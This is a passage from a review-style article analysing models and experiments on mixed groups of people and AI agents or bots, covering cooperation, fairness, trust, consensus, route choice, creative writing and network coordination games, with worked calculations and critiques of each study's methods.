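If b is 2, c is 1 and everyone has four neighbours, the threshold is one third, compared with one half in the donation game without a network. As the number of neighbours grows, the formula approaches c/b, the threshold without a network.

Fu and colleagues also tried neutral agents, which neither give nor take anything. These raised cooperation too, although in the same example they would have to fill two thirds of the places. A neutral agent is in effect an empty place, which reduces contact between cooperators and defectors and leaves each person with fewer neighbours. The effect is almost entirely structural, since the agents do nothing and people have no opinion of them.

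In simulations with 800 places and four neighbours each, cooperation was highest when agents filled 40–50% of the places. With more agents than that, people had few human neighbours to learn from, and cooperation drifted back towards 50%, the level that random switching alone would produce. This decline would probably disappear if people also copied the cooperative agents. As in the invented example, cooperation rises and then falls as the share of agents grows, but in this model it does so without any loss of trust.

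On a network, agents that cooperate with everyone can also destroy existing cooperation. *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks* (Si, He and colleagues, 2024) models scripted bots on a large grid where each member has eight neighbours. In the basic version, 90% of the bots always cooperated and the rest always defected. People could copy the bots, and selection was strong. Without bots, clusters of cooperators survived as long as the benefit of cooperation was at least about nine times its cost. Adding bots reduced cooperation under those conditions. A defector surrounded by cooperative bots earns more than anyone else nearby, so the neighbours copy the defector and the clusters break up.

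This is consistent with the milder result on Booker and colleagues' grid. The benefit there was only twice the cost, so under strong selection there was little cooperation for agents to destroy.

Si and colleagues found that under weak selection, the bots increased cooperation both on the grid and in a population where everyone met everyone. They note that this agrees with earlier simulations, including a 2023 study by Hao Guo and colleagues. In the population where everyone met everyone, the bots made no difference when selection was extremely strong.

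A small change to what people copy also removed the harm on the grid. In another version of the model, each member had a probability of cooperating in each round, and imitators copied this probability rather than the last action. The bots cooperated 90% of the time. Occasionally a bot defected, earned a lot and attracted an imitator, who then became 90% likely to cooperate. With this rule, the bots increased cooperation even under strong selection. People seem unlikely to react this way, because they can see only the bot's defection and would more likely conclude that defecting is profitable.

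### Generous offers and strict refusals

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, neither gets anything. A receiver who cares only about money should accept any offer, but people often turn down low ones.

Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, studied a version of the ultimatum game in which several receivers vote on the offer. They asked people online, in groups of five or ten, how much they would offer and the least they would accept. People made fairer choices when every receiver had to accept than when one acceptance was enough. A model of the same game in which players learn by imitation gave a similar pattern. When the researchers added to the model a few agents that always made fair offers and refused unfair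 ones, fairness could then last even under lenient voting rules. The experiment included no agents, so it supports the model's account of voting rules but doesn't test its prediction about agents.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) separates proposers from receivers, as in hiring, where one side usually makes the offers. The model has 100 humans in each role. A fair offer is 50% of the money and a low offer is 10%. People copy successful members of their own side, including agents.

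Agents that always made fair offers had little effect on human receivers, and under strong selection they had no effect on either side. As in the donation game, this is because the benefit is unconditional, and a receiver gets half from such an agent whether or not they would have accepted less. Agents that refused low offers worked much better, because they made low offers less profitable. One such agent was enough to make both sides fair under weak selection, but it took about 58 under the strongest selection (β = 100).

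Song and colleagues also tested discriminating proposers, which made a fair offer only to receivers who would refuse a low one. About 8 of these were enough under the strongest selection. The exact numbers look doubtful, because imitation should follow payoffs closely at β = 100, and the payoffs imply higher thresholds. With 58 strict agents among 158 receivers, and every human still accepting low offers, a low offer earns 0.9 × 100/158, or about 0.57, while a fair one earns 0.50. Fair offers earn more only with more than 80 strict agents. By the same calculation, refusing low offers earns more than accepting them only with at least 25 discriminating proposers. Under either set of numbers, fewer discriminating proposers are needed than any other type of agent tested.

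Agents that respond to people's behaviour need to know how each person deserves to be treated, but reputations are often unreliable. Someone who refuses to help a known cheat may look like a cheat to people who saw only the refusal. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* models a population with one fixed-strategy agent, which affects how people judge one another as well as what they earn. Even limited contact with the agent changes people's reputations enough for others to recognise such refusals as justified, and cooperation increases.

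### How trust spreads through a team

Cooperation models usually leave out trust or treat it as the same thing as cooperating. *TIP* ("trust inference and propagation"; Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) models trust directly in teams with several people and several robots. In this model, people form a view of a robot from working with it and from what their teammates tell them about it.

Each person keeps two running totals for each robot, positive experience P and negative experience N. Expected trust is P/(P + N), which lies between 0 and 1. The trust that a person reports varies randomly around that value. The totals change in two ways:

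- After working with the robot, P rises by s times the robot's success rate, and N rises by f times its failure rate. The numbers s and f describe how strongly that person reacts to success and failure.
- After a teammate reports their own trust in the robot, the person compares it with theirs. If the teammate's is higher, P rises by the difference, multiplied by the person's trust in the teammate and by a number s′. If it is lower, N rises in the same way, with a number f′.

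Suppose Ana starts with P = 6 and N = 4, so her trust in a drone is 0.60. She works with it and it gets nine out of ten decisions right. If s is 2 and f is 4, P becomes 6 + 2 × 0.9 = 7.8 and N becomes 4 + 4 × 0.1 = 4.4. Her trust rises to 7.8/12.2, or about 0.64.

In the next session, Ana's teammate Ben uses the drone and reports a trust of 0.30. Ana's trust in Ben is 0.80, and her f′ is 5. N rises by 5 × 0.80 × (0.64 − 0.30) = 1.36, to 5.76, and her trust in the drone falls to 7.8/13.56, or about 0.58. Ben's one report more than cancels the effect of nine correct decisions. If Ana had trusted Ben at only 0.20, her trust in the drone would have fallen to 0.62.

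Two people with the same experience of the same machine can therefore trust it differently because they have different colleagues. A study with one person and one agent would not show this. Oddly, if Ana and Ben stop using the drone in the model and only exchange ratings, their views move closer together and their totals keep growing, as if they were gaining new evidence about it.

Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people. Each pair looked for threats in simulated scenes over 15 sessions, with help from two drones that were right 90% and 60% of the time. In every session, each person worked with one drone, chosen at random, and rated their trust in it. The partners then exchanged ratings, and each rated their trust in the drone the other had used. The study measured trust by these self-reported ratings, not by how often people followed a drone's advice.

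The model's root-mean-square error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one, compared with 0.085 and 0.107 for a version that ignored teammates' reports. The difference was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Guo and colleagues fitted the model separately to each person's ratings of each drone and measured the error on those same ratings. The full model has six parameters and the simpler one has four, so the full model could hardly have done worse. The simpler version also can't change someone's trust in a drone they didn't use that session, although the experiment asked for a new rating every time. A better test would fit the model to the first ten sessions and predict the last five.

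People also rated the second drone immediately after seeing their teammate's score, which may have anchored their own ratings. Reports might not matter as much in a team where people mention an agent only when something goes wrong. *Modeling and Evaluating Trust Dynamics in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2024) addresses another omission by making trust depend on how a robot's performance compares with what people expected.

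### From simulated people to real ones

*Can AI make society less selfish?* (Kish, 2026), Michigan State University's announcement of Hintze and Adami's study, claims in its subtitle that the agents "override natural human greed". The study had no human participants. It shows that if people respond to payoffs in a certain way, matching agents make cooperation the profitable choice. Experiments would need to test whether people do respond that way, and Hintze and Adami list emotions, social norms and cognitive biases among the factors their model omits.

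The most important unknown is β, which sets how closely people's imitation follows earnings. It largely determines whether always-helping agents transform a population, do nothing or destroy existing cooperation, and there is no reason to expect one value for all people and settings. People also do more than imitate. Tsvetkova and colleagues conclude from experiments that people often wait for someone else to cooperate first, but become more likely to exploit others once they see many cooperators. Simulated people who follow the imitation rule do neither deliberately. Most of the models also fix who meets whom, but in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups* (Shirado and Christakis, 2020), bots raised cooperation among real people by changing their connections.

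Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) review the field in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* and conclude that even a small fraction of very simple agents can have a large effect on a population. They also note that current models do not easily capture differences in how societies see machines, differences between agents, or changes in laws and norms about AI while people are adapting to it. Models usually treat agents as independent, although many agents may belong to one company and act together. Few models connect short experiments with the long-run outcomes that the equations describe.

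A fixed rule also describes language-model agents poorly. Fu and colleagues ran simulations with such agents but gave them set policies such as "always cooperate". *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) instead treats both the human and AI populations as evolving.

Researchers could settle the disagreement over copying by experimenting with real people. They could add bots that always help to a group and vary only whether people can see how the bots treat others. The bots would affect earnings equally in both conditions, so if cooperation rose only where people could see this, imitation would be the likely reason.

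## Coordination experiments that vary the mix of people and agents

Experiments with real people have varied the mix in different ways. One experiment kept half of the players as agents and changed how they were spread across teams. Another let all players interact with one another and changed the number of agents.

### The group formation game

In *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, Takko, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021) placed 30 players on a network, ten each in red, green and blue. Players of each colour tried to form one connected cluster, but could move only by swapping places with a neighbour of another colour. The network was a grid with a few extra long-distance links, which gave each player four or five neighbours.

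The colours took turns, one per round. In each round, players of that colour could each ask one neighbour to swap, and the neighbour could accept or refuse. A game ended when the players reached the maximum score or after 15 rounds, so each player had at most five chances to ask and ten to answer. Players could see their neighbours' colours and cluster sizes, and the size of each colour's largest cluster. They couldn't see colours elsewhere in the network or talk to each other.

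Each player earned:

- 5 points if their own colour had a cluster of at least 6
- 7 more points if that cluster reached 9 or 10
- 4 points for each other colour with a cluster of 9 or 10

The maximum was therefore 5 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 20, and players lost the points if the cluster shrank. A total of 27 points over a series of up to three games earned a cinema ticket. The game is mainly a coordination problem, since everyone can reach 20 points together, but some conflict arises because a player who leaves a cluster of 6 to help another colour risks 5 points.

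The agents imitated people from an earlier experiment. Bhattacharya, Takko and colleagues (2018), in *Group formation on a small-world*, ran the game with people only and paid everyone for the average progress of all three colours. They then fitted a formula to the players' choices. When it is an agent's turn to ask, each neighbour of another colour gets the weight

exp(2.61 − 4.06a − 3.80b + 2.91m)

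Here a is the size of the agent's own cluster, b is the size of the neighbour's cluster, and m is the average cluster size among all the agent's neighbours with the same colour as that neighbour. All three are fractions of the maximum size, 10. The numbers come from the fit to the 30-player games. Staying put has a weight of 1, and the agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its weight.

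Suppose a blue agent in a cluster of 5 has a red neighbour in a cluster of 2, another red neighbour in a cluster of 7, and a green neighbour in a cluster of 4. It asks to swap with the red player in the small cluster 53% of the time, the green player 22% and the other red player 8%, and it stays put 17% of the time. The most likely swap is helpful because it would move the red player from the small cluster next to the larger red one. Agents ask for fewer swaps when their own cluster is larger. With the same neighbours but a cluster of 9, this agent would stay put just over half the time. A rule also stops agents from asking for a swap when both players are in clusters larger than 6.

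These agents are closest to scripted bots because they follow a fixed rule, although the parameters of that rule came from data on people. They also imitated people reasonably well. In simulations of the earlier game, groups of 30 agents finished within 21 rounds 66% of the time, while people had finished three games out of four.

### Two ways to divide the same agents

Takko and colleagues ran their experiment in 2018 with 30 volunteers at Aalto University in Finland. The volunteers first played four all-human games. The researchers then split them into two sets of 15 and added 15 agents to each set without telling anyone. One set played five games in which every colour had five people and five agents. The other played four games in which one colour was all human, one was evenly mixed and one was all agents. The researchers also simulated 100 games with only agents.

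Half of the players were agents in both hybrid setups, but the possible contacts were different. Only players of different colours can swap, so the pairs that matter are those between colours. When all three colours are evenly mixed, any two of them have 5 × 5 = 25 human-human pairs, 50 human-agent pairs and 25 agent-agent pairs, and there are three such combinations of colours. In the separated setup, the all-human and mixed colours have 50 human-human and 50 human-agent pairs between them. The all-human and all-agent colours have 100 human-agent pairs, and the mixed and all-agent colours have 50 human-agent and 50 agent-agent pairs. The table combines this arithmetic with the average number of swap requests that Takko and colleagues counted:

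| Setup | Human-human pairs | Human-agent pairs | Agent-agent pairs | Requests per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All human | 300 | 0 | 0 | 61 |
| Evenly mixed colours | 75 | 150 | 75 | 90 |
| Separated colours | 50 | 200 | 50 | 86 |
| All agent (simulated) | 0 | 0 | 300 | 61 |

People alone reached the full 20 points in all four games. Both hybrid setups did worse, and the evenly mixed one had the lowest average score. The all-agent games averaged below the maximum but above either hybrid. This surprised the researchers, whose earlier simulations had suggested hybrid groups would be faster than people alone.

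Takko and colleagues attribute the evenly mixed setup's poor result to its larger number of agent-agent interactions. This explanation seems inconsistent with the all-agent games, which had only agent-agent interactions and still did better than both hybrid setups.

This ranking cannot arise if each type of pair has a fixed success rate. Going from separated to evenly mixed colours replaces 50 human-agent pairs with 25 human-human and 25 agent-agent pairs. If that lowers the score, human-agent pairs must do better than the average of the other two types. Both hybrids should then score above the midpoint between the all-human and all-agent games, and so above the all-agent games, which they did not. Unless the gap between the two hybrids was due to chance, something other than the number of each type of pair must have mattered. Takko and colleagues describe that gap as minor in one place and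 significant in another.

They also suggest that people had more control over how the game developed when all the players of one colour were human, which seems more plausible. This explanation is still structural, but it concerns the make-up of whole teams.

The agents asked for swaps more often than people did, but that can't fully explain why the hybrid games had more requests, because agents playing among themselves made only 61. Agents probably broke up clusters that people then had to rebuild. Some of the difference may also be because the all-human games were shorter, since they stopped as soon as everyone had 20 points.

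People's overall activity, meaning how often they made or accepted a request when they could, did not differ clearly between the setups, but they accepted requests more readily in the hybrid games. Takko's master's thesis on the same experiment, *Study on modelling human behavior in cooperative games* (2019), concludes that the bots changed people's behaviour. This can be true even without a clear difference in overall activity, because that measure combines requests and acceptances at every cluster size.

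### Structure or a clash of goals

Players' attitudes to machines had little chance to affect this experiment because players could not tell agents from people and learned about the agents only at the end. However, the researchers did not measure attitudes, so a few suspicious players could have gone unnoticed.

The comparison between the two hybrids is close to an ideal test of structure, because they had the same share of agents, the same agent rule and the same information for players, but different arrangements. However, a different set of 15 people played each hybrid, so the nine games are closer to two independent observations than to nine, and one set may just have had better players.

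The order of the games may also have contributed to the gap between the all-human and hybrid games, because the all-human games always came first. Practice should have improved performance in the later hybrid games, but tiredness may have hurt it, since the session lasted four hours.

The agents also had a different goal from the people they played with. They imitated people who earned rewards for the progress of all three colours, while the people in their groups earned points at cluster sizes of 6 and 9. If an agent leaves a cluster of 9 to help a stranded neighbour, each player of its own colour loses 7 points and everyone else loses 4 until somebody repairs the cluster. Takko and colleagues suspect this mismatch contributed to the poor results. It would also explain why all-human groups did well and all-agent groups did fairly well, since the players in each shared one way of playing.

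The experiment therefore supports the behaviour explanation at least as well as the structural one. Researchers could separate the two by fitting new agents to the all-human games played for points, then repeating both hybrid arrangements with many groups. If the evenly mixed teams still did worst, structure would be the likely cause.

### From no agents to three quarters

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, by Chen, Liu, Hu and Li, varied the number of agents in groups of 24 that played 40 rounds of a description game. In each round, the software paired the players at random and showed everyone the same tangram, an ambiguous figure made of flat geometric pieces. Each player wrote one English sentence about it, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. Higher scores earned more money. The people were recruited from Chinese universities,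 and the agents used Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a language model that can read images. Players knew that a partner might be an AI, but not which players were AIs or how many.

To measure consensus, Chen and colleagues used software that turns each sentence into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to sentences with similar meanings. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences are unrelated. Consensus strength is the average similarity over all 276 pairs of players in the last round. The researchers also corrected for each player's habitual style, but this correction cancels out in the group average.

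| Agents (of 24) | Human-human pairs | Human-agent pairs | Agent-agent pairs | Consensus strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 276 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 3 (12.5%) | 210 | 63 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 8 (33.3%) | 120 | 128 | 28 | 0.53 |
| 12 (50%) | 66 | 144 | 66 | 0.59 |
| 18 (75%) | 15 | 108 | 153 | 0.73 |

Compared with the all-human group, consensus was 8% stronger with three agents, 23% weaker with eight, 15% weaker with twelve, and slightly stronger with eighteen.

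Groups can reach similar levels of consensus in very different ways, so the researchers also measured how far people and agents moved towards each other. For each player, they calculated how much closer the player had moved, by their last sentence, to the average position of the other side's first sentences. In the group with three agents, the agents moved 0.82 on average and the people 0.58, though three agents are too few for a reliable comparison. In all the groups with more agents, people moved significantly further towards the agents than the agents did towards them.

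The group with three agents settled on final descriptions with words like "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with eighteen settled on words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for how much a description compares the figure to something real, the group with three agents averaged 0.80 and the group with eighteen averaged 0.05.

### How much of the dip is arithmetic

Consensus strength is an average over every pair of players, including pairs of agents. Agents start out much more similar to each other than people do because they share a model. Adding agents therefore eventually raises the score, even if nobody changes how they write.

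Suppose, using invented numbers, that similarity is always 0.70 between two people, 0.45 between a person and an agent, and 0.95 between two agents. With the pairs in the table, consensus strength would be 0.70, 0.65, 0.61, 0.63 and 0.74 as the number of agents rises from 0 to 18. As in Chen and colleagues' results, consensus is weakest with eight agents and recovers with eighteen, although it falls less. The curve is a U, the reverse of the earlier inverted U, because human-agent pairs are the least similar. The example does not explain the rise with three agents.

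One experiment gives some evidence that people and agents find it hard to agree with each other on descriptions. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), partners took turns describing one of ten tangrams so that the other could pick it out of a grid. Over five blocks of ten turns, pairs of people improved from 81% correct to 93%, and pairs of GPT-5 agents from 56% to 99%. Human-agent pairs started at 54% and reached only about 70%. People mostly compared the tangrams to things such as an ice skater, and soon cut their messages from 20 words to 6. Agents described shapes and angles to each other in very long messages, which they hardly shortened.

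Jones and colleagues then told the agent to use short comparisons, as people do. Its messages with people became as short as those between people, and 59% of its partners believed it was human. Human-agent pairs still made significantly more mistakes than pairs of people, so people's attitudes toward agents are unlikely to be the main cause. Agents seem to interpret the figures differently from people, and changing their style alone doesn't fix this.

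This suggests that the dip occurs when people and agents each have enough members to keep their own way of describing the figure. When a group is mostly people or mostly agents, the few others adapt to the majority, because people can agree among themselves and agents already agree. The measured movements only partly fit this explanation, since people moved further than agents even in the groups with eight and twelve agents.

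Judging by the participant numbers, there was only one group of 24 at each agent share, which is the biggest weakness. Groups playing this kind of game can settle on different descriptions by chance. If a few players suggested "rabbit" early in one group, that group would reach a strong consensus for reasons unrelated to its agents. Very small p-values don't solve the problem, because players in the same group influence each other. All the groups also described the same tangram. The large fall with eight agents is probably real, given the results on pairs, but the rise with three could easily be chance.

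### Changing the agents instead of their number

Chen and colleagues ran three more groups with eight agents and sixteen people, changing only the agents. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners and those in another to stick to their own wording. In the third group, they used a smaller version of the model.

They estimated the agents' influence on the words and ideas in the final descriptions. For each word that survived to the end, they checked whether agents or people had used it more when it first appeared, adjusting for the number of each. They did the same for groups of descriptions with similar content. They then divided the agents' score for ideas by their score for words. A ratio above 1 means that agents shaped the ideas more than the wording.

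| Agents in the group of 24 | Consensus strength | Ideas-to-words ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8 original agents | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 8 told to imitate partners | no significant change | 0.34 |
| 8 told to keep their own wording | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| 8 using the smaller model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The result for the smaller model is probably the most important in the experiment, because it shows that an agent share of one third doesn't damage consensus by itself. Consensus rose from 0.53 to 0.73, slightly above the level in the all-human group, even though the share of agents, the random pairing and the information stayed the same. Chen and colleagues think that the smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so it influenced people less and they agreed with each other more easily. The agents that stuck to their own wording had the opposite effect, which fits this explanation.

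If this is right, structure still matters, but its effect depends on how the agents behave. Eight agents can hold out as a bloc against sixteen people only if they behave consistently. The percentages at which the pattern changes may well differ with every new model, so they would be a poor guide to how many agents a real team should have. Each of these variations also involved only one group.

### Whether people resisted the agents

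After the game, Chen and colleagues showed each person nine of that person's earlier exchanges. For each exchange, they asked whether the partner had been a human or an AI, and how willing the person would be to adopt the partner's description on a scale from 1 to 5. Willingness was 0.46 points lower for partners that people judged to be AI, after controlling for how similar the description was to the person's own and to the group's. In the group with eighteen agents, however, people were more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they judged to be AI than from those they judged to be human. That group had only six people, and they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

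This is some evidence for the attitude explanation, but the willingness people reported in a questionnaire may differ from how they acted in the game, where imitation was rewarded. People also had to guess from the descriptions who was an AI. Someone who found a description cold and geometric may have disliked it for that reason and also concluded that an AI wrote it. In that case, believing that an AI wrote it did not cause the reluctance.

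### When players gain by choosing differently

Agents that respond alike help a group agree but hinder it when members need to spread out. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, by Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, reports a route-choice experiment with eight rooms at each agent share. In each room, 20 players chose between two identical roads for 40 rounds. A trip took 20 minutes plus 80 times the fraction of players on that road, so an even split gave everyone 60 minutes. Before each choice, a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers might switch to it.

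The GPT agents almost always avoided the road that the message named. People in all-human rooms chose it about half the time, which kept traffic balanced, with an average trip of 61.8 minutes. In mixed rooms, people chose it 65% of the time with 5 agents, 83% with 10 and 91% with 15. The average trips, in minutes, were:

| Agents (of 20) | People | Agents | Whole room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
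| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

People compensated for the imbalance the agents created until there were too few people to do so. If 15 agents all take one road and 5 people all take the other, the trips last 80 and 40 minutes, and the people cannot bring the average below 70 by choosing differently.

Replacing people with agents therefore never produced the recovery seen in the description game, and all-agent groups of the same size did worst, at about 96 minutes. The imbalance between the roads increased with the agent share in all eight sets of rooms. Recruitment timing differed somewhat between agent shares, so the agent share may not explain all of the increase.

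Attitudes toward AI probably had little to do with the result. Players knew that some of the others were AI, but their final guesses of the AI share averaged 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%. They adapted strongly to the traffic with only a vague idea of who was causing it. They often changed roads after a slow trip and mostly kept to the same road after a fast one, which is enough to explain how they found the emptier road.

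### When variety is the goal

Groups in the description game fail if they don't converge, but a team of writers may not want to converge. Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, studied this with stories on a five-by-five grid. In each of 25 rounds, a new participant at every position chose a story from neighbouring positions, rewrote it creatively and passed it on. All the stories descended from one about a man who can't find his key until he hears his cat playing with it indoors.

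The researchers compared a network of people, a network of GPT-4o agents and a mixed network, without telling participants who had written what. They describe the mixed network as half human, but the reported totals imply 254 people and 371 calls to GPT-4o, so agents may have written closer to 59% of the mixed network's stories.

A network's diversity score was higher when its stories shared fewer distinctive words. The all-agent network began with the most diverse stories, but its score fell by 0.034 over the experiment. The mixed network's score started about as low as the all-human network's, rose by 0.098 and finished highest of the three. People tended to keep John, the cat and the key, while agents dropped them and drifted towards the same cosmic themes, with words like "celestial" and "dreams". In the mixed network, people kept parts of the story that agents would have dropped, and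 agents introduced ideas that people would not have added.

A separate group of people rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity without knowing who had written them. The all-agent stories averaged 3.57, the all-human ones 2.48 and the mixed ones 2.33. A company that wanted one impressive story would have done best with agents alone, at least on this easy task, but the mixture would have given it the widest range of stories after many rounds of rewriting.

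The number of participants again corresponds to one network of each kind. A larger experiment with a similar design, *Hybrid Human–AI Societies Balance Creativity and Diversity*, used 1,363 people and 7,865 AI bots. It also found the highest diversity in mixed networks, this time with high creativity, and people wrote more varied stories there than in human-only networks. Networks that combined different AI models, such as GPT and Claude, got part of the same benefit without any people. Some of the advantage of mixed groups in this task therefore seems to come from having members with different habits.

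## Network experiments that vary where agents are placed

An agent in a network affects the people it is linked to and, through them, people it is not linked to. Its reach depends on its position. In a line of five people, the person in the middle has two neighbours and is at most two steps from everyone, while a person at one end has one neighbour and is four steps from the other end. Some experiments place the same agents in different positions, and others use agents to change who is connected to whom.

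### The colour-matching game

Shirado and Christakis (2017) ran 230 online games with 4,000 people for *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*. Each network had 20 positions, and players could switch between green, orange and purple at any time. The goal was for no two neighbours to have the same colour. Players saw only their own and their neighbours' colours. Everyone's bonus of up to $3 shrank until the group reached the goal, and a group that hadn't finished after five minutes got no bonus. No player could gain at the others' expense, so this was purely a coordination problem.

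Every network had a solution, but groups could get stuck before they found it. Suppose Maya and Omar are neighbours and both are green. Each also has one orange neighbour and one purple neighbour, so any colour they pick clashes with someone and neither gains by switching. If Maya switches to orange anyway, she clashes with her orange neighbour, Lena. Lena's only other neighbour is green, so she can switch to purple, which removes all the conflicts. But if everyone makes only moves that reduce their own conflicts, Maya never switches and the group stays stuck.

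In 180 of the games, three scripted bots replaced three people, and the other players were not told. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, or kept its own colour if no other was less common. Some bots instead picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The bots occupied the three positions with the most links (hubs), the three with the fewest (the edge), or random positions.

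The table gives the percentage of games that groups finished and the median time, counting unfinished games as 300 seconds. Groups made up only of people finished 67% of their games, with a median time of 232 seconds.

| Position of the bots | No randomness | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 60%, 171 s | 85%, 103 s | 50%, 298 s |
| Edge | 50%, 267 s | 65%, 159 s | 70%, 71 s |
| Random | 45%, 300 s | 55%, 269 s | 50%, 297 s |

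Only the hub bots with 10% randomness did significantly better than people alone (p = 0.015). Hub bots with no randomness reduced the number of conflicts, but deadlocks lasted longer. With 30% randomness, deadlocks were shorter but there were more conflicts overall. With 10% randomness, there were fewer conflicts and deadlocks were shorter. The bots helped most in networks with few solutions.

Bots at the edge had less influence on deadlocks because they had only two neighbours. Those neighbours could use at most two of the three colours, so an edge bot always had a free colour and could never be stuck.

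Bots didn't help in general. In seven of the nine conditions, groups with bots finished fewer games than people alone, although none of these differences was statistically significant. The best result is also less certain than its p-value suggests, because one of nine comparisons could easily look good by chance. However, adjusting for how hard each network was strengthens that result (p = 0.005).

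The evidence for an effect of position is weaker than the evidence for an effect of randomness. According to the experiment's supplementary information, hub positions were not significantly better than randomly chosen positions in a model that considered position and randomness separately (p = 0.109). Position mattered only in combination with the right amount of randomness and a hard network. Bots at the edge of the network with 30% randomness had the fastest median, at 71 seconds, but 6 of those 20 games never finished, so this result may be due to chance.

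Moving a bot to a hub also gives it more contacts. The networks had about 37 links, and bots made up 15% of the members whether they were placed at hubs or at the edge. Three hub bots typically had at least six links each, so they were involved in at least 15 links (roughly 40%), even if all three were linked to each other. Three edge bots were involved in at most six (16%). The experiment therefore can't show whether a central position matters for any reason other than the extra contact.

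### Effects on people the bots never met

The hub bots with 10% randomness also shortened deadlocks between people who had no link to a bot. A person's odds of making a move that increased conflicts rose by about a fifth for each additional neighbour that was one of these bots, while people at the edge of the network made fewer such moves than usual. People therefore experimented more near the hubs, where deadlocks are hard to escape, and behaviour was more stable elsewhere.

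The other hub bots changed people's behaviour in less useful ways. When the bots never moved at random, people became more rigid too, and those with a moderate number of links got stuck for longer. When the bots moved at random 30% of the time, people across the whole network became more erratic.

The more randomly neighbouring bots behaved, the less satisfied people were with their neighbours. They liked the bots with no randomness best, although slightly random bots helped the group more, so satisfaction alone would not have identified the more useful bots. Attitudes to machines can't explain the improvement, since players didn't know about the bots, and a follow-up with labelled bots found no significant difference.

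The researchers also tried fixing the colours of three hubs to match a known solution. Groups finished 18 of those 20 games, with a median time of 133 seconds. The slightly random bots did about as well using information only about their own neighbours.

Effects like these may not spread as far when the problem is cooperation. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 play a public goods game in which each player shared with five neighbours. In some games they added artificial players that always contributed everything or nothing, placed so that almost everyone had exactly one as a neighbour. People gave more when a neighbour gave a lot, and were just as likely to give less when a neighbour gave little. The increase in giving did not spread beyond direct neighbours.

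Suri and Watts had suggested a reason to expect this. If Maya turns orange next to Lena, Lena has a conflict and must change colour, which may force her other neighbours to change too. But if Maya becomes more generous, Lena can keep the money without giving more herself.

### A bot that gives nothing

*Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks* (Shirado, Hou and Jung, 2023) reports a more surprising result about position. The experiment put 496 people in 120 groups to play a sharing game in which five players were arranged in a line. In each of ten rounds, every player had 30 units that they could divide between their neighbours but couldn't use themselves. Any units they didn't give away were lost. Players earned $1 for every 200 units they received.

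In this game, the two players next to the centre hold stronger positions than the centre player. Suppose each player looks for one partner with whom to exchange everything, and the two players next to the centre each choose at random between the centre and the player at their end of the line. These two always find a partner, because the end player is available if the centre is taken. The centre player finds one 75% of the time, missing out only when both choose the ends. The end players find one only 62.5% of the time. In all-human groups, earnings followed the same order.

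One bot then replaced one person, again without the others knowing. The bot was either "stingy" and never gave anything, or "reciprocal" and gave away all 30 units every round, in proportion to what each neighbour had given it.

A stingy bot in the centre of the line splits the other players into two pairs, so each person has exactly one willing partner. The bot's neighbours learn that it gives them nothing, so they stop giving to it and have all 30 units left for the person on their other side. If the same bot sits beside the centre, one end player has no willing partner, and two of the other three compete for the one between them.

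The results mostly fit this reasoning. Players rated their satisfaction from −3 to 3. With the stingy bot in the centre, average satisfaction was 1.10, compared with 0.59 for people in the same four positions in all-human groups. The bot lowered average satisfaction from 0.35 to −0.16 when placed beside the centre and made no significant difference when placed at the end.

The stingy bot at the centre mostly helped the weakest players, who were at the ends of the line. Their satisfaction rose from −0.43 to 1.36, while satisfaction beside the centre fell from 1.62 to 0.81. Average earnings fell from 223 to 207 units, which was not a significant change. A central player who shares everything gives away 300 units over the game, or 75 for each of the other four, whereas the bot gave away nothing. Earnings fell so little because people shared more with each other as the game went on.

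The limited supply of units explains why a stingy neighbour can make people more reciprocal. Someone with 30 units to give who receives 20 from each of two neighbours can't return 20 to both. In all-human groups, people usually repaid gifts of up to about 20 units in full but only partly repaid larger ones. In groups with a stingy bot, they repaid large gifts too.

Reciprocal bots had much less effect. In the centre they gave everything away, but people responded by wasting 29% of their own units, compared with 24% in all-human groups, so earnings hardly rose. However, a reciprocal bot placed beside the centre raised satisfaction to 0.90, probably because it treated its neighbours more fairly than people in that strong position did.

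This is one of the clearest demonstrations of the structure explanation, because the same bot with the same rule helped in one position and did harm in the next. Placing the bot is also nearly the same as leaving a seat empty, as with the neutral agents in Fu and colleagues' model. However, the averages for whole groups are not very certain. Each condition had 15 to 19 groups, and the main results (p = 0.044 and p = 0.049) come from one-sided tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. The researchers had registered those predictions in advance, but two-sided tests would not have been significant. The improvement for the end players is much more convincing (p < 0.001).

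### Bots that change who is connected to whom

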